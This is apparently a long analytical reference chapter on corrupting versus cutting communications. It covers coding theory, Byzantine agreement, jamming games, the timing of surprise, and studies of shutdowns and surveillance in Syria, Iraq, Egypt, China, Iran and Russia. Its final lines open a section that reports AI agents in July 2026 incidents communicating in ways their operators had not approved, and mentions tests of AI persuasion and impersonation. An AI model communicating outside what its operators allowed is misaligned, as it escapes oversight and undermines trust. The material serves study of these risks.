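Coding theory is the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. It distinguishes an erasure, which is a message the receiver knows is missing, from an error, which is a false message the receiver does not know is false.

Suppose a lookout sends the word "safe" or "danger" five times, and the receiver expects five copies and goes by the majority of those that arrive. If four copies disappear, the fifth still gives the answer. If an adversary falsifies two copies, the true ones still outnumber the false ones three to two, but if he falsifies three, the receiver gets the wrong answer. A false copy does twice the damage of a missing one because it removes a true copy and adds a vote for the wrong answer.

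The same rule holds for more efficient codes. A code assigns a string of digits, called a codeword, to each possible message. Its minimum distance, d, is the smallest number of positions in which any two codewords differ. After d−1 erasures, any two codewords still differ in at least one surviving position, so the receiver can tell which was sent. To correct errors, the received string must be closer to the true codeword than to any other, which limits the code to (d−1)/2 errors, rounded down. Sending a message five times is a code with d = 5, so it can correct four erasures or two errors.

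If some copies are missing and others false, the receiver can recover the message as long as twice the number of false copies plus the number of missing copies is less than d. An adversary who removes three of the five copies needs to falsify only one of the other two to produce a tie. This is a mathematical version of the advice behind Jones' dilemma, that a lie works better when the victim has fewer sources to check it against.

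A receiver who only wants to know whether someone is tampering has an easier task, because any disagreement among the five copies reveals it. The adversary has to falsify all five to go unnoticed. If the receiver can work out which copies are false, he can discard them, which turns errors into erasures.

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which people can send information over it reliably, using long and well-designed codes. If a channel randomly erases a share p of binary digits, its capacity is 1−p per digit. If it randomly flips that share, turning zeros into ones and ones into zeros, its capacity is 1−H(p), where

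H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

At p = 0.11, the erasing channel has a capacity of 0.89 and the flipping channel about 0.50. Sending 1,000 digits of information therefore takes at least 1,124 digits on the erasing channel and about 2,000 on the flipping channel.

The gap between the two capacities is widest when p is one third, at about 0.58. When p reaches one half, the flipping channel has no capacity, while the erasing channel still has a capacity of 0.5. Above one half, the flipping channel's capacity rises again. A channel that flips every digit is as good as a perfect one, because a receiver who knows this can flip them all back. An adversary using this method therefore destroys the most information by flipping half the digits, which leaves the receiver unable to tell true digits from false ones.

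These formulas assume random damage at a known rate. An adversary who chooses which digits to attack can do more harm by damaging the same number of them. If he flips more than about a quarter of the digits, or erases more than about half, no binary code can guarantee recovery of the message unless it carries almost no information per digit.

### Agreement in a group with traitors

Coding theory deals with one sender and one receiver, but a group trying to organize also has to make sure its members act on the same plan. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is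 loyal, it must be the order he gave.

If the messages carry no signatures, the generals can guarantee this only when more than two-thirds of them are loyal. Three generals therefore cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. Since he cannot rule this out, Lieutenant 1 must attack whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 2 reports. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can then make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

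With four generals, each lieutenant passes on the order he received and then follows the majority. One lying lieutenant is outvoted. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same set of reports, so they reach the same decision. The method takes nine messages. With seven generals and two traitors, it takes 156, which is a lot for people with few working links.

The generals can handle missing messages more easily than false ones. They can agree in advance to treat silence as an order to retreat, so a traitor gains little by sending nothing. But a general can tell that a message is missing only if there is a limit on delivery times and the generals' clocks agree closely enough. Lamport and colleagues report, without giving the proof, that generals who cannot synchronize their clocks cannot solve the problem, even if the worst a traitor can do is stay silent.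 An adversary could therefore cause some of the same confusion as false messages by delaying real ones unpredictably.

### Five independent paths

Messages often have to pass through relays, which are other people or machines. Dolev (1982) proved in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty and the number of faulty members is less than half the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. Dolev (1981) had already shown in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* that the same limits apply even if members do not know the network's layout.

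Suppose an honest sender has five separate paths to a receiver, each through a different relay. To guard against two corrupted relays, the receiver accepts a message only if three paths deliver the same version. Two corrupted relays cannot produce three matching lies, and the other three paths still deliver the truth. An adversary who corrupts three relays can make the receiver believe a lie, but has to cut all five paths to stop every copy from arriving.

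The comparison between three corrupted relays and five cuts assumes the receiver will believe a single copy. If he insists on three matching copies, he will reject a true message when three paths are down, because only two copies can reach him. An adversary can then silence him with three cuts, the same as the number of relays it must corrupt to deceive him. He could relax the rule when he sees paths fail, but then an adversary might cut some paths and corrupt a relay on one of the others.

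The paths also have to be independent. Five messaging apps that use the same phone mast are one path to anyone who controls the mast. Dolev also assumes that members know who belongs to the network and which neighbor handed them each message, so a relay cannot pose as several others. Maurer, Tixeuil and Defago (2014) point out that the requirement for more than twice as many paths as corrupted relays holds only if the network's links stay the same. Networks whose links come and go, as they might in a disaster, need a different condition.

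### What signatures change

Signatures remove most of the advantage of corrupting relays. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and that anyone can check a signature. Under those assumptions, the loyal generals can agree on a plan despite any number of traitors, provided they can reach each other through other loyal generals. This holds even for three generals with one traitor. If the commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other, the lieutenants exchange the orders, see his signature on both and know that he is a traitor. They then follow a rule they agreed on beforehand.

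If a relay on any of the five paths alters a signed message, the receiver will notice and discard it. The signature thus turns an error into an erasure, and altering the message achieves no more than dropping it. One honest path is enough to deliver the message, so an adversary has to corrupt or cut all five to stop it.

The members have to exchange signing keys, or some means of checking them, over a route the adversary has not corrupted. A signature proves only that someone had the right key, not that the signer is telling the truth or acting freely, which is why a captured operator is so useful to his captors. An adversary can also resend an old message with its genuine signature. Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering messages to prevent this. The receiver also has to act on a failed check, which SOE's Dutch section did not do.

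### A meeting that may not be safe

The results so far concern whether a message gets through correctly. The harm a message does depends on what people would have done without it. The following example is not from a published source, and its numbers were chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

A group is deciding whether to attend a meeting that has a 0.6 probability of being safe. The group gains 1 if it attends a safe meeting, loses 2 if it attends an unsafe one, and gets 0 if it stays away. A lookout knows whether the meeting is safe and sends "safe" or "danger". An adversary changes a share q of the "danger" messages to "safe" and leaves the "safe" messages alone.

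Without any message, attending has an expected value of 0.6×1 − 0.4×2 = −0.2, so the group stays away and gets 0. With an honest channel, it attends only safe meetings, and its expected value is 0.6. Once the adversary interferes, a group that attends whenever it reads "safe" also attends a share q of the dangerous meetings, which lowers its expected value to 0.6 − 0.8q. This is negative when q exceeds 0.75.

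A group that knows q can stop believing the channel once q exceeds 0.75. Its expected payoff is therefore the larger of 0 and 0.6−0.8q, which is never worse than having no channel. A group that trusts every message keeps attending, and its expected payoff falls to −0.2 at q = 1.

| Share q | Adversary falsifies a share q of warnings; group knows q | Adversary falsifies a share q of warnings; group trusts every message | Channel randomly loses a share q of all messages |
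|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

An adversary who only wants to harm the group can reduce its result to 0 by cutting the channel completely. Corrupting the channel does more harm only if he falsifies more than three-quarters of the warnings while the group believes he falsifies fewer.

This is consistent with coding theory, in which errors are worse than erasures, because the comparisons are different. Coding theory compares falsifying part of the traffic with losing the same part. The meeting example gives the same ranking when the adversary can reach only part of the traffic. At q = 0.5, falsifying half the warnings alters a fifth of all messages and leaves the group with 0.2, while randomly losing half of all messages leaves it with 0.3. Lying loses its advantage when the alternative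 is a complete cut, because a group that knows how much the adversary lies can always ignore the channel. Coding theory usually assumes that the receiver also knows how much corruption to allow for. If three of his five copies are false when he has allowed for two, he is in the same position as the trusting group.

A group can also be too suspicious. If the adversary falsifies only a tenth of the warnings, the channel is still worth 0.52. But if the group finds one forgery and concludes that most warnings are false, it will stay home and get 0. The adversary then needs very little forging to achieve the same effect as cutting the channel, so he might want the group to find the forgery.

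The harm also depends on what the group would do without a message, because a false message is worse than a missing one only if it leads the group to do something worse than that default. Suppose the meeting is safe with probability 0.8. Attending without a message is now worth 0.4, so the group would go anyway. If the adversary turns every warning into "safe", a trusting group still gets 0.4, the same as if he had cut the channel. To do more harm than that, he would have to turn "safe" into "danger" and keep the group away from safe meetings.

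An adversary who can listen to a channel loses what he overhears if he cuts it. If he values that at more than 0.6 in the same units, he should prefer an honest channel that he can read to no channel. He may do better still by corrupting it moderately. If he falsifies 70 percent of the warnings and the group knows it, the channel loses nearly all its value to the group, but the remaining 0.04 gives them a reason to keep using it, so he can still read their messages. If he falsified 80 percent, a well-informed group would stop relying on the channel and perhaps stop sending messages on it.

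### Eavesdropping or jamming

*An eavesdropping and jamming dilemma with sophisticated players* (Garnaev and Trappe, 2022) models a similar choice for radio. A transmitter sends data over several frequencies at once, and an adversary can eavesdrop or jam, but not both at the same time. The transmitter chooses between two ways of dividing its power among the frequencies, one best against eavesdropping and the other best against jamming, without knowing which the adversary will do. An adversary that jams divides its own power in one fixed way.

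The transmitter's payoff is the amount of data it delivers secretly and without jamming. When the adversary eavesdrops, the payoff is the receiver's data rate minus the adversary's. In the paper's numerical example, with four frequencies and equal power on both sides, the payoffs are as follows.

| Transmitter prepares for | Adversary eavesdrops | Adversary jams |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | 0.936 | 2.536 |
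| Jamming | 0.741 | 3.014 |

The adversary wants the payoff to be low, so whichever way the transmitter prepares, the adversary does better by eavesdropping. Knowing this, the transmitter prepares for eavesdropping and gets a payoff of 0.936. This is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

The result changes with the payoffs. The adversary always eavesdrops if eavesdropping would let less data through than jamming even when the transmitter has prepared for eavesdropping. It always jams if jamming would let less data through than eavesdropping even when the transmitter has prepared for jamming. Otherwise both sides choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the four payoffs.

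Garnaev and Trappe then add a reward for being unpredictable, which makes both sides mix their choices more. In their example, this can raise the transmitter's expected payoff to 1.161. An adversary that sometimes jams just to be unpredictable uses its more damaging option less often.

*To Eavesdrop or Jam, That is the Question* (Garnaev and Trappe, 2014) analyzes an earlier game in which both sides can adjust their power and each option has its own costs. In this game, by contrast, the adversary prefers jamming, or a mixture of jamming and eavesdropping, to eavesdropping alone. The two games differ in several other ways, so adjustable power may not fully explain the different results. But together they show that whether it is better to listen or jam can depend on technical details such as signal strength and the jammer's control over its power.

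*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Secret and Reliable Communication* (2016) adds the risk of getting caught. In its model, jamming can reveal the adversary, while eavesdropping is safe but may be of little use if the adversary cannot act on the information in time. The user can also go silent for a while, which makes the jammer easier to detect if it keeps transmitting.

In these games, an overheard message counts much the same as one that never arrives. That makes sense for a military headquarters whose plans lose their value once the enemy knows them. But people who only want to tell each other where to find clean water may not care who is listening, and for them jamming does far more damage than eavesdropping. The games also leave out false messages, so they do not compare corrupting communications with cutting them off.

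### When to spend a secret advantage

An adversary who has been reading a channel has to decide when to risk losing it. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats double agents and broken codes as resources that their owner can use to surprise an enemy, at the risk of revealing them. The owner has to decide whether to use the resource on today's event or save it for a more important one.

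Axelrod illustrates this with a die. A higher roll stands for a more important event, and waiting for a good roll costs money. A player who cashes in on any roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, the most possible. Waiting for a five or higher lowers it to $6, and a player who waits for a six loses $3 on average. It is better to let minor events pass, but waiting for the most important one can lose more than it gains.

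Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, apply the idea to secret ways into an enemy's computers. They describe each resource with two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work in the next period, such as a year, if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work then if he does not. The owner picks a threshold T and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. If p is the probability that they do, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of a gain of 1 next period, then the resource is worth

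V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)].

The best threshold maximizes V. Axelrod and Iliev calculate it for stakes equally likely to be any whole number from one to six, with w at 0.9 and Stealth at half of Persistence. When Persistence is 0.1, the owner should use the resource at once, even for stakes of one, because he will probably lose it anyway. He should wait for stakes of at least three when Persistence is 0.9, and at least four when it is 1.

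Stealth has the opposite effect, because an owner who can use a resource without losing it has little reason to save it. This suggests different thresholds for listening and cutting. A cut that permanently ends the attacker's access has a Stealth of 0, so with Persistence at 0.9 the formula gives a threshold of four. Listening that leaves no trace has a Stealth equal to its Persistence, and its best threshold is one, so the attacker should listen all the time. Corrupting would usually fall between the two, depending on how likely the users are to discover a forgery.

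Waiting becomes more attractive if a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the six stakes with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With Persistence at 0.9 and Stealth at 0.45, the formula gives a best threshold of 16, the second-highest value. The threshold was three on the ordinary die. MI5 used the agents the Germans trusted most in much the same way, saving them for the Normandy landings.

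In the meeting example, if the lookout's messages have been accurate for months, the group will reasonably expect q to be low. An adversary who has been listening all that time can then falsify the one warning that matters most. For that message q is 1, even though the group's estimate was right for every earlier one.

Axelrod and Iliev test their ideas against four cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet's Persistence was probably low, because it depended on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have found and fixed. Its Stealth was good, because its designers hid it well enough that it went undetected for 17 months. Low Persistence and good Stealth both favor early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

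The paper's example of a mistake is China's halt to exports of rare earths, materials used in electronics, during a dispute with Japan in 2010. China controlled 97 percent of world exports and could probably have kept that position for years. Japan quickly released the ship's captain at the center of the dispute, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. In the paper's terms, China used a resource with high Persistence and low Stealth when the stakes were moderate.

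The cases are weak evidence for the model because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the probabilities and stakes after they knew what had happened. Almost any decision to act early looks right if one assumes the stakes were high. An academic made a similar objection in a University of Kent blog post, writing that the model requires people to guess probabilities and measure things they cannot measure. The model is more useful for showing whether each factor favors acting sooner or later than for choosing exactly when to act.

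### What the models leave out

The models count corrupted relays and cuts, but they don't measure how hard each is to achieve. An adversary with wire cutters might make five cuts long before he could take over three relays and write messages their users would believe. To forge a convincing message, he has to know what the users expect and how the supposed sender writes. The models also give every message or digit the same weight, although an adversary may need to change only the name of a meeting place.

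None of the models explains how people come to trust or distrust a channel. In the meeting example, one group knows q exactly and another trusts everything, but real people would probably be somewhere in between. They might keep using a bad channel because they have no other, or give up a good one after a single forgery. They also learn, and Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that their model needs extending to cases where each side can attack and respond to the other. In Axelrod's version, the stakes do not depend on whether the owner uses his resource, but in practice a successful deception may make the next event more or less important.

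The meeting example also treats the group as a single person. Suppose half the members believe a "safe" message and half do not. Those who attend may be too few to accomplish anything, and the meeting may still be dangerous. If the adversary had cut the channel, everyone would have stayed home. The generals' problem covers this kind of split, but its solutions guarantee only that loyal members will act on the same information. If a lookout is sincerely mistaken about the danger, the members may all agree to attend a dangerous meeting.

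## Statistical studies of phone and internet access in conflict

A government facing rebels or protesters often controls the phone and internet networks they use. It can monitor traffic, send its own messages or shut the network off, and its decisions affect whole provinces at a time. Researchers have compared violence and protest across places and periods with different levels of access. Their findings are more relevant to scattered people trying to organize than the record of one army reading another's signals is, but they are harder to interpret because governments and phone companies don't choose at random where and when people have service.

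### Targeted killings in Syria

The Syrian government kept the internet running for most of the civil war that began in 2011, but occasionally shut it down. In *Pulling the plug*, Gohdes (2015) argued that governments have a reason to time blackouts with larger operations against armed opponents, who find it harder to organize when their communications stop. She compared daily counts of documented killings by the government with nationwide outages between March 2011 and September 2013. Killings rose just before and during the outages, according to a summary by the digital rights group EFF.

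The government might instead have cut the internet to hide atrocities. Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* gives two reasons why Gohdes rejected this explanation. Fighting had already increased on the day before a blackout, and the people killed during blackouts were more likely to be civilians, while those killed at other times were more likely to be insurgents. The second reason is weak, since a government has more reason to hide killing civilians than killing insurgents. The first is better, though officials who wanted to hide an offensive might have cut the network late.

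The Syrian government also may not have caused every outage. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA documents, has claimed that the NSA accidentally caused the longest one, in November 2012. By his account, its hackers disabled a core router at a major Syrian internet provider while trying to install spying software on it, which cut off the country's internet. If he is right, that outage is not evidence of Syrian strategy.

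Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, compared areas within Syria. She used text-classification software to sort reports of killings into targeted ones, in which the killers singled out the victim, and untargeted ones. Gohdes (2014) presented an early version of the result in slides at a hackers' conference. One killing in four was targeted in governorates (provinces) with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in governorates with no access.

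She attributes the difference to online surveillance, which helped the government identify particular opponents, especially in areas it did not fully control. Without that information it could still shell a neighborhood, but it had more trouble finding the organizer who lived there. The government also reportedly launched attacks on Facebook users that let a third party read and change their content, according to PRIO (2015), a Norwegian peace research institute. Its agents also tortured people to get their passwords.

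The main threat to this inference is that the war may have determined both internet access and the type of killing. A government that has lost a town can't easily arrest people there, so it may both bomb the town and cut its internet. Killings may also be harder to document where nobody can get online, which is why Gohdes paid attention to unreported deaths.

A lower share of targeted killings also doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer of them. Suppose the government kills 100 selected people and 300 others in one province, and 100 selected people and 900 others in another. The targeted share is 25 percent in the first province and 10 percent in the second, although the government found the same number of selected people in both. The Syrian figures therefore fit the claim that cutting the internet deprived the government of intelligence, but they also fit the simpler explanation that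 it bombed the disconnected areas more heavily.

### Mobile phones in Iraq and Africa

Two studies of mobile phone coverage found opposite effects on violence. *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) found that new coverage in Iraq reduced insurgent attacks. *Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach, 2013) found that coverage in Africa made organized violence more likely.

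| | Iraq (Shapiro and Weidmann) | Africa (Pierskalla and Hollenbach) |
|---|---|---|
| Places compared | 63 districts, and the areas around 1,859 phone towers | 10,674 squares, each about 55 km across |
| Violence | 168,730 insurgent attacks, 2004–2009, from military reports | Deadly events in organized conflicts, 2008–2010, mostly from news reports |
| Design | Violence before and after new towers went into service | Violence in squares with and without coverage the year before |
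| Main estimate | 10 percent fewer attacks in a district in the month after a one-standard-deviation increase in new towers (1.8 towers) | A rise of 0.5 to 3 percentage points in the chance of a violent event in a year, from a base of about 1 percent |

The district estimate for Iraq is statistically weak. The version that gives the 10 percent figure is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if towers had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large up to one time in ten. Some other versions are significant at the usual 5 percent level. The effect faded after about two months.

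Shapiro and Weidmann got stronger results from individual towers. They counted attacks around each tower for 120 days before and after it went into service, and compared towers that brought service to new areas with towers that added capacity where phones already worked. Attacks fell by 0.67 more per fifteen days around towers whose coverage was at least half new than around the others, a difference of about 40 percent of the average. If the phone company had simply put towers where it correctly expected violence to fall, attacks should have fallen around both kinds.

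Violence also fell in a four-kilometer ring around the new coverage, so the towers did not seem to push insurgents into neighboring areas. The decline was clearest for roadside bombs, although phones gave insurgents more ways to set them off.

The main concern about the Iraqi study is that companies may have built towers where they expected peace. The people who built the network told the researchers that violence had little effect on when towers went up, and that slow officials and disputes over land titles caused many of the delays. But construction did slow in some of the most violent places and months, and the statistical controls may not fully account for this.

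Estimates for Africa may be too high because phones help news travel. Journalists may never hear of a killing in a village without phone coverage, so new coverage could appear to increase violence when it only increases reporting. News reports also often place an event in the nearest large town, which is where phone companies build towers first. Shapiro and Weidmann raised both objections and thought the true effect was probably much smaller than the published estimates.

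Pierskalla and Hollenbach had anticipated the reporting problem. They counted only events that killed someone, which journalists are less likely to miss. They also found a weaker effect far from capitals, where one would expect phones to improve reporting most. When they compared each square with itself over three years, which removes fixed differences between places, coverage still raised the chance of violence by about one percentage point.

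They also used the quality of a country's business regulation to predict where companies would provide coverage, assuming that regulation affects violence only through phones. This gave an increase of 29 percentage points, about ten times their next-largest estimate. Such a large increase is hard to believe and suggests that well-regulated countries differed from the others in ways that had nothing to do with phones.

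Bailard (2015) repeated the African analysis with ethnic groups instead of map squares and tested two possible explanations for the link. She found mixed support for both and described the process as still largely a "black box".

### Who listens and who informs

Both estimates could be right. Shapiro and Siegel's *Coordination and security* describes how mobile phones help rebels coordinate attacks but also help civilians inform on them. Which effect is stronger depends on whether civilians want to inform, whether they can do so safely, and whether anyone can act on what they say. In Iraq, American and Iraqi forces could raid a house soon after a tip, but Shapiro and Weidmann point out that many African governments lacked the means to use such information.

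They also tried to separate the effect of informers from that of interception. Intercepted calls are most useful for finding senior insurgents who operate over a wide area, so interception should reduce violence across a district, but not especially near a new tower. Tips from residents should also reduce violence near the tower, which is what happened. The effect was also largest in Sunni areas, where insurgents had been best able to punish people they suspected of informing. This evidence is indirect, because the US military keeps its records of tips and intercepts secret.

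In an example from a US Navy officer, a special operations unit helped a phone company restore service west of Fallujah in early 2007, after two years without it. The officer said that local opponents of the insurgency then became much better at gathering intelligence and passing it on.

Insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq treated phone networks differently. The Taliban ordered companies to turn off their towers at night and destroyed some, because villagers were phoning in tips. Iraqi insurgents attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and threatened companies that were slow to put up towers. If the estimate for Iraq is right, the phone network hurt the insurgents on balance, even though they protected it.

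An open network allows people to volunteer tips. A commander deciding whether to destroy an enemy radio net seldom has to consider this benefit, because enemy soldiers rarely call him with information. A government gets tips only if some of the population prefers it to the rebels. A government that nobody will help would still gain from interception, but the Iraqi study gives less reason to think that interception alone would reduce violence.

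### Egypt's shutdown of January 2011

In the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of protest, President Hosni Mubarak's government shut down internet and mobile phone service across Egypt. By that evening protesters had overwhelmed the police, and the army was taking over from the police in Cairo. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

Hassanpour (2017) argues in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* that the shutdown helped the protests spread. In an earlier version of the study, summarized by Slee (2011), he counted eight protests in different parts of Cairo after the shutdown, compared with one main gathering in Tahrir Square before it. An observer from Human Rights Watch said the police could no longer control the crowds because there were "too many protests in too many places."

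Hassanpour's explanation relies on a model in which people join a protest once a large enough share of their contacts have joined. Someone with hundreds of online contacts sees that most are staying at home, even if a few are protesting. When the internet goes down, that person hears mainly from family and neighbors, and if several of them are protesting, the share appears much higher. In the model, a shutdown can also discourage protest, because a person whose only protesting friends live across town would lose touch with them.

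He suggests that the shutdown also angered people who had not cared about politics, made them go outside to find out what was happening, and left the protests without a single center. *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’* (2013) reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 15 middle-class activists, who were among the Egyptians most dependent on phones and the internet, though people who took part in a successful uprising may remember the obstacles as having helped.

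We cannot know from a single shutdown what would have happened without it. Activists had already called for a large protest on Friday 28 January, and crowds could leave from mosques all over the city after midday prayers. That alone might have produced several gatherings. Slee found Hassanpour's account possible but was not convinced.

Egypt shows that cutting communications does not reliably keep people at home. The protesters had a common grievance, a square that everyone knew, and neighbors they could talk to. A group whose members are far apart would have none of these.

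### Later shutdowns in Africa

African governments have continued to use shutdowns. The African Digital Rights Network counted at least 190 in 41 countries between 2016 and 2024, with the annual number rising from 14 in 2016 to 28 in 2024, according to Macharia's *Africa's internet shutdowns double as digital crackdowns rise*. The research institute ISS cites a lower count for 2024 from the campaign group Access Now, 21 shutdowns in 15 countries. Good Authority's *Why are so many African leaders shutting off the Internet in 2019?* (2019) gives a much higher count for the early years, at least 119 in 2016 and 2017 alone. These totals differ so much that they must be based on different definitions, so a trend in one series may partly reflect how its compilers count.

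The sources agree more about when governments cut the internet. Good Authority found that they tended to do so after intense demonstrations had challenged their hold on power. *Internet shutdowns in Africa*, an article by the German outlet Netzpolitik, also links shutdowns to elections, coups and ethnic conflict.

*Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) examines how protesters in African countries responded to deliberate shutdowns and concludes that protests can survive them. But governments usually cut the network when protests are already growing, so large crowds during a shutdown do not prove that the shutdown enlarged them. A protest that shrinks afterwards may likewise have been about to shrink anyway. To isolate the effect of a shutdown, researchers would need a comparison with similar protests that governments left connected.

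Many people also stay online. Polity's *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa* (2026) describes activists using foreign SIM cards, satellite links, and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. These tools help some people more than others, since satellite equipment costs money and a virtual private network needs a working connection. Zimbabwe's government has also disrupted the opposition's organizing by slowing the mobile internet without cutting it off.

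### Flooding a network with posts

China's government blocks many websites and deletes many posts, and it also publishes its own posts. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied the government's posts in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017). Their main source was a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southeastern China. The emails, from 2013 and 2014, contained nearly 44,000 posts that government employees had written while posing as ordinary citizens.

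King, Pan and Roberts found that these writers almost never argued with the government's critics, though many observers had assumed that the government paid them to do so. About 80 percent of the posts were cheerleading, such as praise for the country or tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and most of the rest offered mild praise or suggestions. The posts came in bursts, often around events that might have led to protest. Bursts followed riots in the western region of Xinjiang in 2013 and a bombing at a railway station in the region's capital in 2014.

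King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the government wanted to change the subject. People arguing about a riot are still talking about it and may draw others in. If the page fills with patriotic slogans, the discussion may move on, and readers have to scroll past the slogans to find a post about where people are meeting.

King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. They extrapolated this figure from one district's leaked emails, which is the weakest step in the study. To test whether they could identify the writers elsewhere, they asked suspected writers whether they had written such posts. Some 59 percent said yes, close to the 57 percent among writers known from the leaked emails. This result is better evidence for their method of finding the posts than for the national total.

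The study shows what the government posted and when, but it does not measure whether the posts worked. A discussion that faded after a burst of slogans might have faded anyway, or because censors deleted the angrier posts. An earlier study by the same three researchers found that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online while removing posts that might lead to collective action. The two methods complement each other, since deletion removes calls to meet and the slogans add other material to the discussion that remains.

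Flooding is a form of corrupting, as this reference uses the term, because the posts' authorship is false and their number makes genuine messages harder to find. Individual posts may still contain nothing false. Flooding avoids the main difficulty of forging a message from a particular person, because no reader has to act on any one post. But it requires a large staff, and it works better on a public forum than among a few people who know each other and can ignore strangers.

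### Iran and Russia in 2025 and 2026

Iran shut down most of its internet during the war with Israel in June 2025. A government spokeswoman said that cyberattacks were disrupting banks and that the enemy was controlling drones over the internet. Authorities may therefore cut their own network to deny it to a foreign attacker, and a shutdown for that reason is weak evidence of how they would treat domestic opponents.

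The next major shutdown did concern domestic opponents. On 8 January 2026, as protests that had begun over the currency's collapse spread across the country, the authorities cut Iran off again. Security forces killed large numbers of protesters over the following nights, and the death toll is still disputed, partly because so little information got out. This resembles the pattern Gohdes found in Syria, where blackouts accompanied bursts of state violence.

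Iran's street protests largely subsided and its government survived, unlike Mubarak's. This doesn't show that the blackout was responsible, because the shooting would have kept many people at home even with the internet working. Iranian security forces were willing to fire on crowds, while Egypt's army stayed practically neutral, and that difference may explain the outcomes better than the phone and internet shutdowns do. Iran cut its internet for a third time when the United States and Israel attacked at the end of February.

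Iran has tried to make such shutdowns less disruptive by building a domestic network that can keep banks and official services running without the global internet. It has also given some officials and approved journalists phone lines without the usual filters. These measures help the government cut off ordinary users while continuing to communicate itself.

Russia has been moving people to a messaging service that the state can more easily monitor. In 2025 it chose Max, owned by the technology company VK, as its national messenger. That August the communications regulator restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying that fraudsters and saboteurs used them. From 1 September every new phone sold in Russia had to come with Max installed. Officials also put Max on the list of services that keep working when the authorities shut down mobile internet, which they have often done to hinder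 Ukrainian drones. The restrictions on Telegram in February 2026 added to the pressure to switch.

Unlike WhatsApp, Max does not encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and its privacy policy allows it to share users' data with the authorities. The Russian measures are a peacetime version of selective cutting, with the advantage that the government can set up the new channel in advance, as the Dutch police did with Hansa.

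Tens of millions of people registered with Max within months, but registrations do not show how people use it. Russians who distrust it may use Max for school notices and discuss politics over a virtual private network or in person. No published study has measured whether the move to Max helped the police find opponents or reduced protest.

### When governments cut

Governments usually leave the network on while they feel secure and cut it when they fear losing control. According to abuaardvark's Substack review of Gohdes's book *Repression in the Digital Age*, an open network lets the authorities watch their opponents and arrest particular people, but it also lets protests grow. Once the protests threaten to become uncontrollable, stopping them can seem worth the loss of information. The authorities may then lash out at anyone who might be an opponent, because they no longer know whom to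 look for.

Shutdowns also lose governments money and support. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, estimated that Egypt's five days offline caused at least $90 million in direct losses. A shutdown stops card payments, keeps companies from reaching their customers, and makes people who were ignoring a protest realize that something serious is happening. In Zimbabwe, a crackdown in January 2019 left at least 12 people dead and more than 600 in prison. Good Authority reports that protesters saw the shutdown there as an attempt to hide the violence. The High Court ruled the shutdown illegal within days. A government that expects to stay in power has to deal with these consequences, so the value of listening to communications only partly explains its reluctance to cut them off.

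In the data, open, monitored networks are associated with firmer control. Killings were more selective in connected parts of Syria, and attacks in Iraq fell where phone service arrived. Blackouts accompanied mass violence in Syria and the Egyptian government's loss of control over Cairo's streets. Much of this association probably arises because governments cut access when they are already losing control. Iran's government cut the network during a crisis and kept power, but carried out a massacre to do so. The tower comparison in Iraq is the estimate least exposed to this problem, because a phone company chose the timing. However, it measures what happened when a network was added, and people who have just lost one they relied on may behave differently.

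## What tests and incidents show about AI systems corrupting human communication

People made the decisions in the cases described so far. The evidence about AI systems comes from experiments on how well they persuade and impersonate people, and from two incidents in July 2026. In both incidents, AI agents, which are models that work through a task on their own by taking many actions on a computer, communicated in ways their operators had not approved.

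An AI may not choose to do everything it can. One that could forge a convincing message might still prefer to cut the channel, and one that tried to deceive people might do it badly. Researchers decided what the AI would attempt in the experiments, so the results measure ability. The incidents are better evidence of what models do without instructions, but neither incident gave the agents much reason to cut anyone off.

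### Persuasion by text

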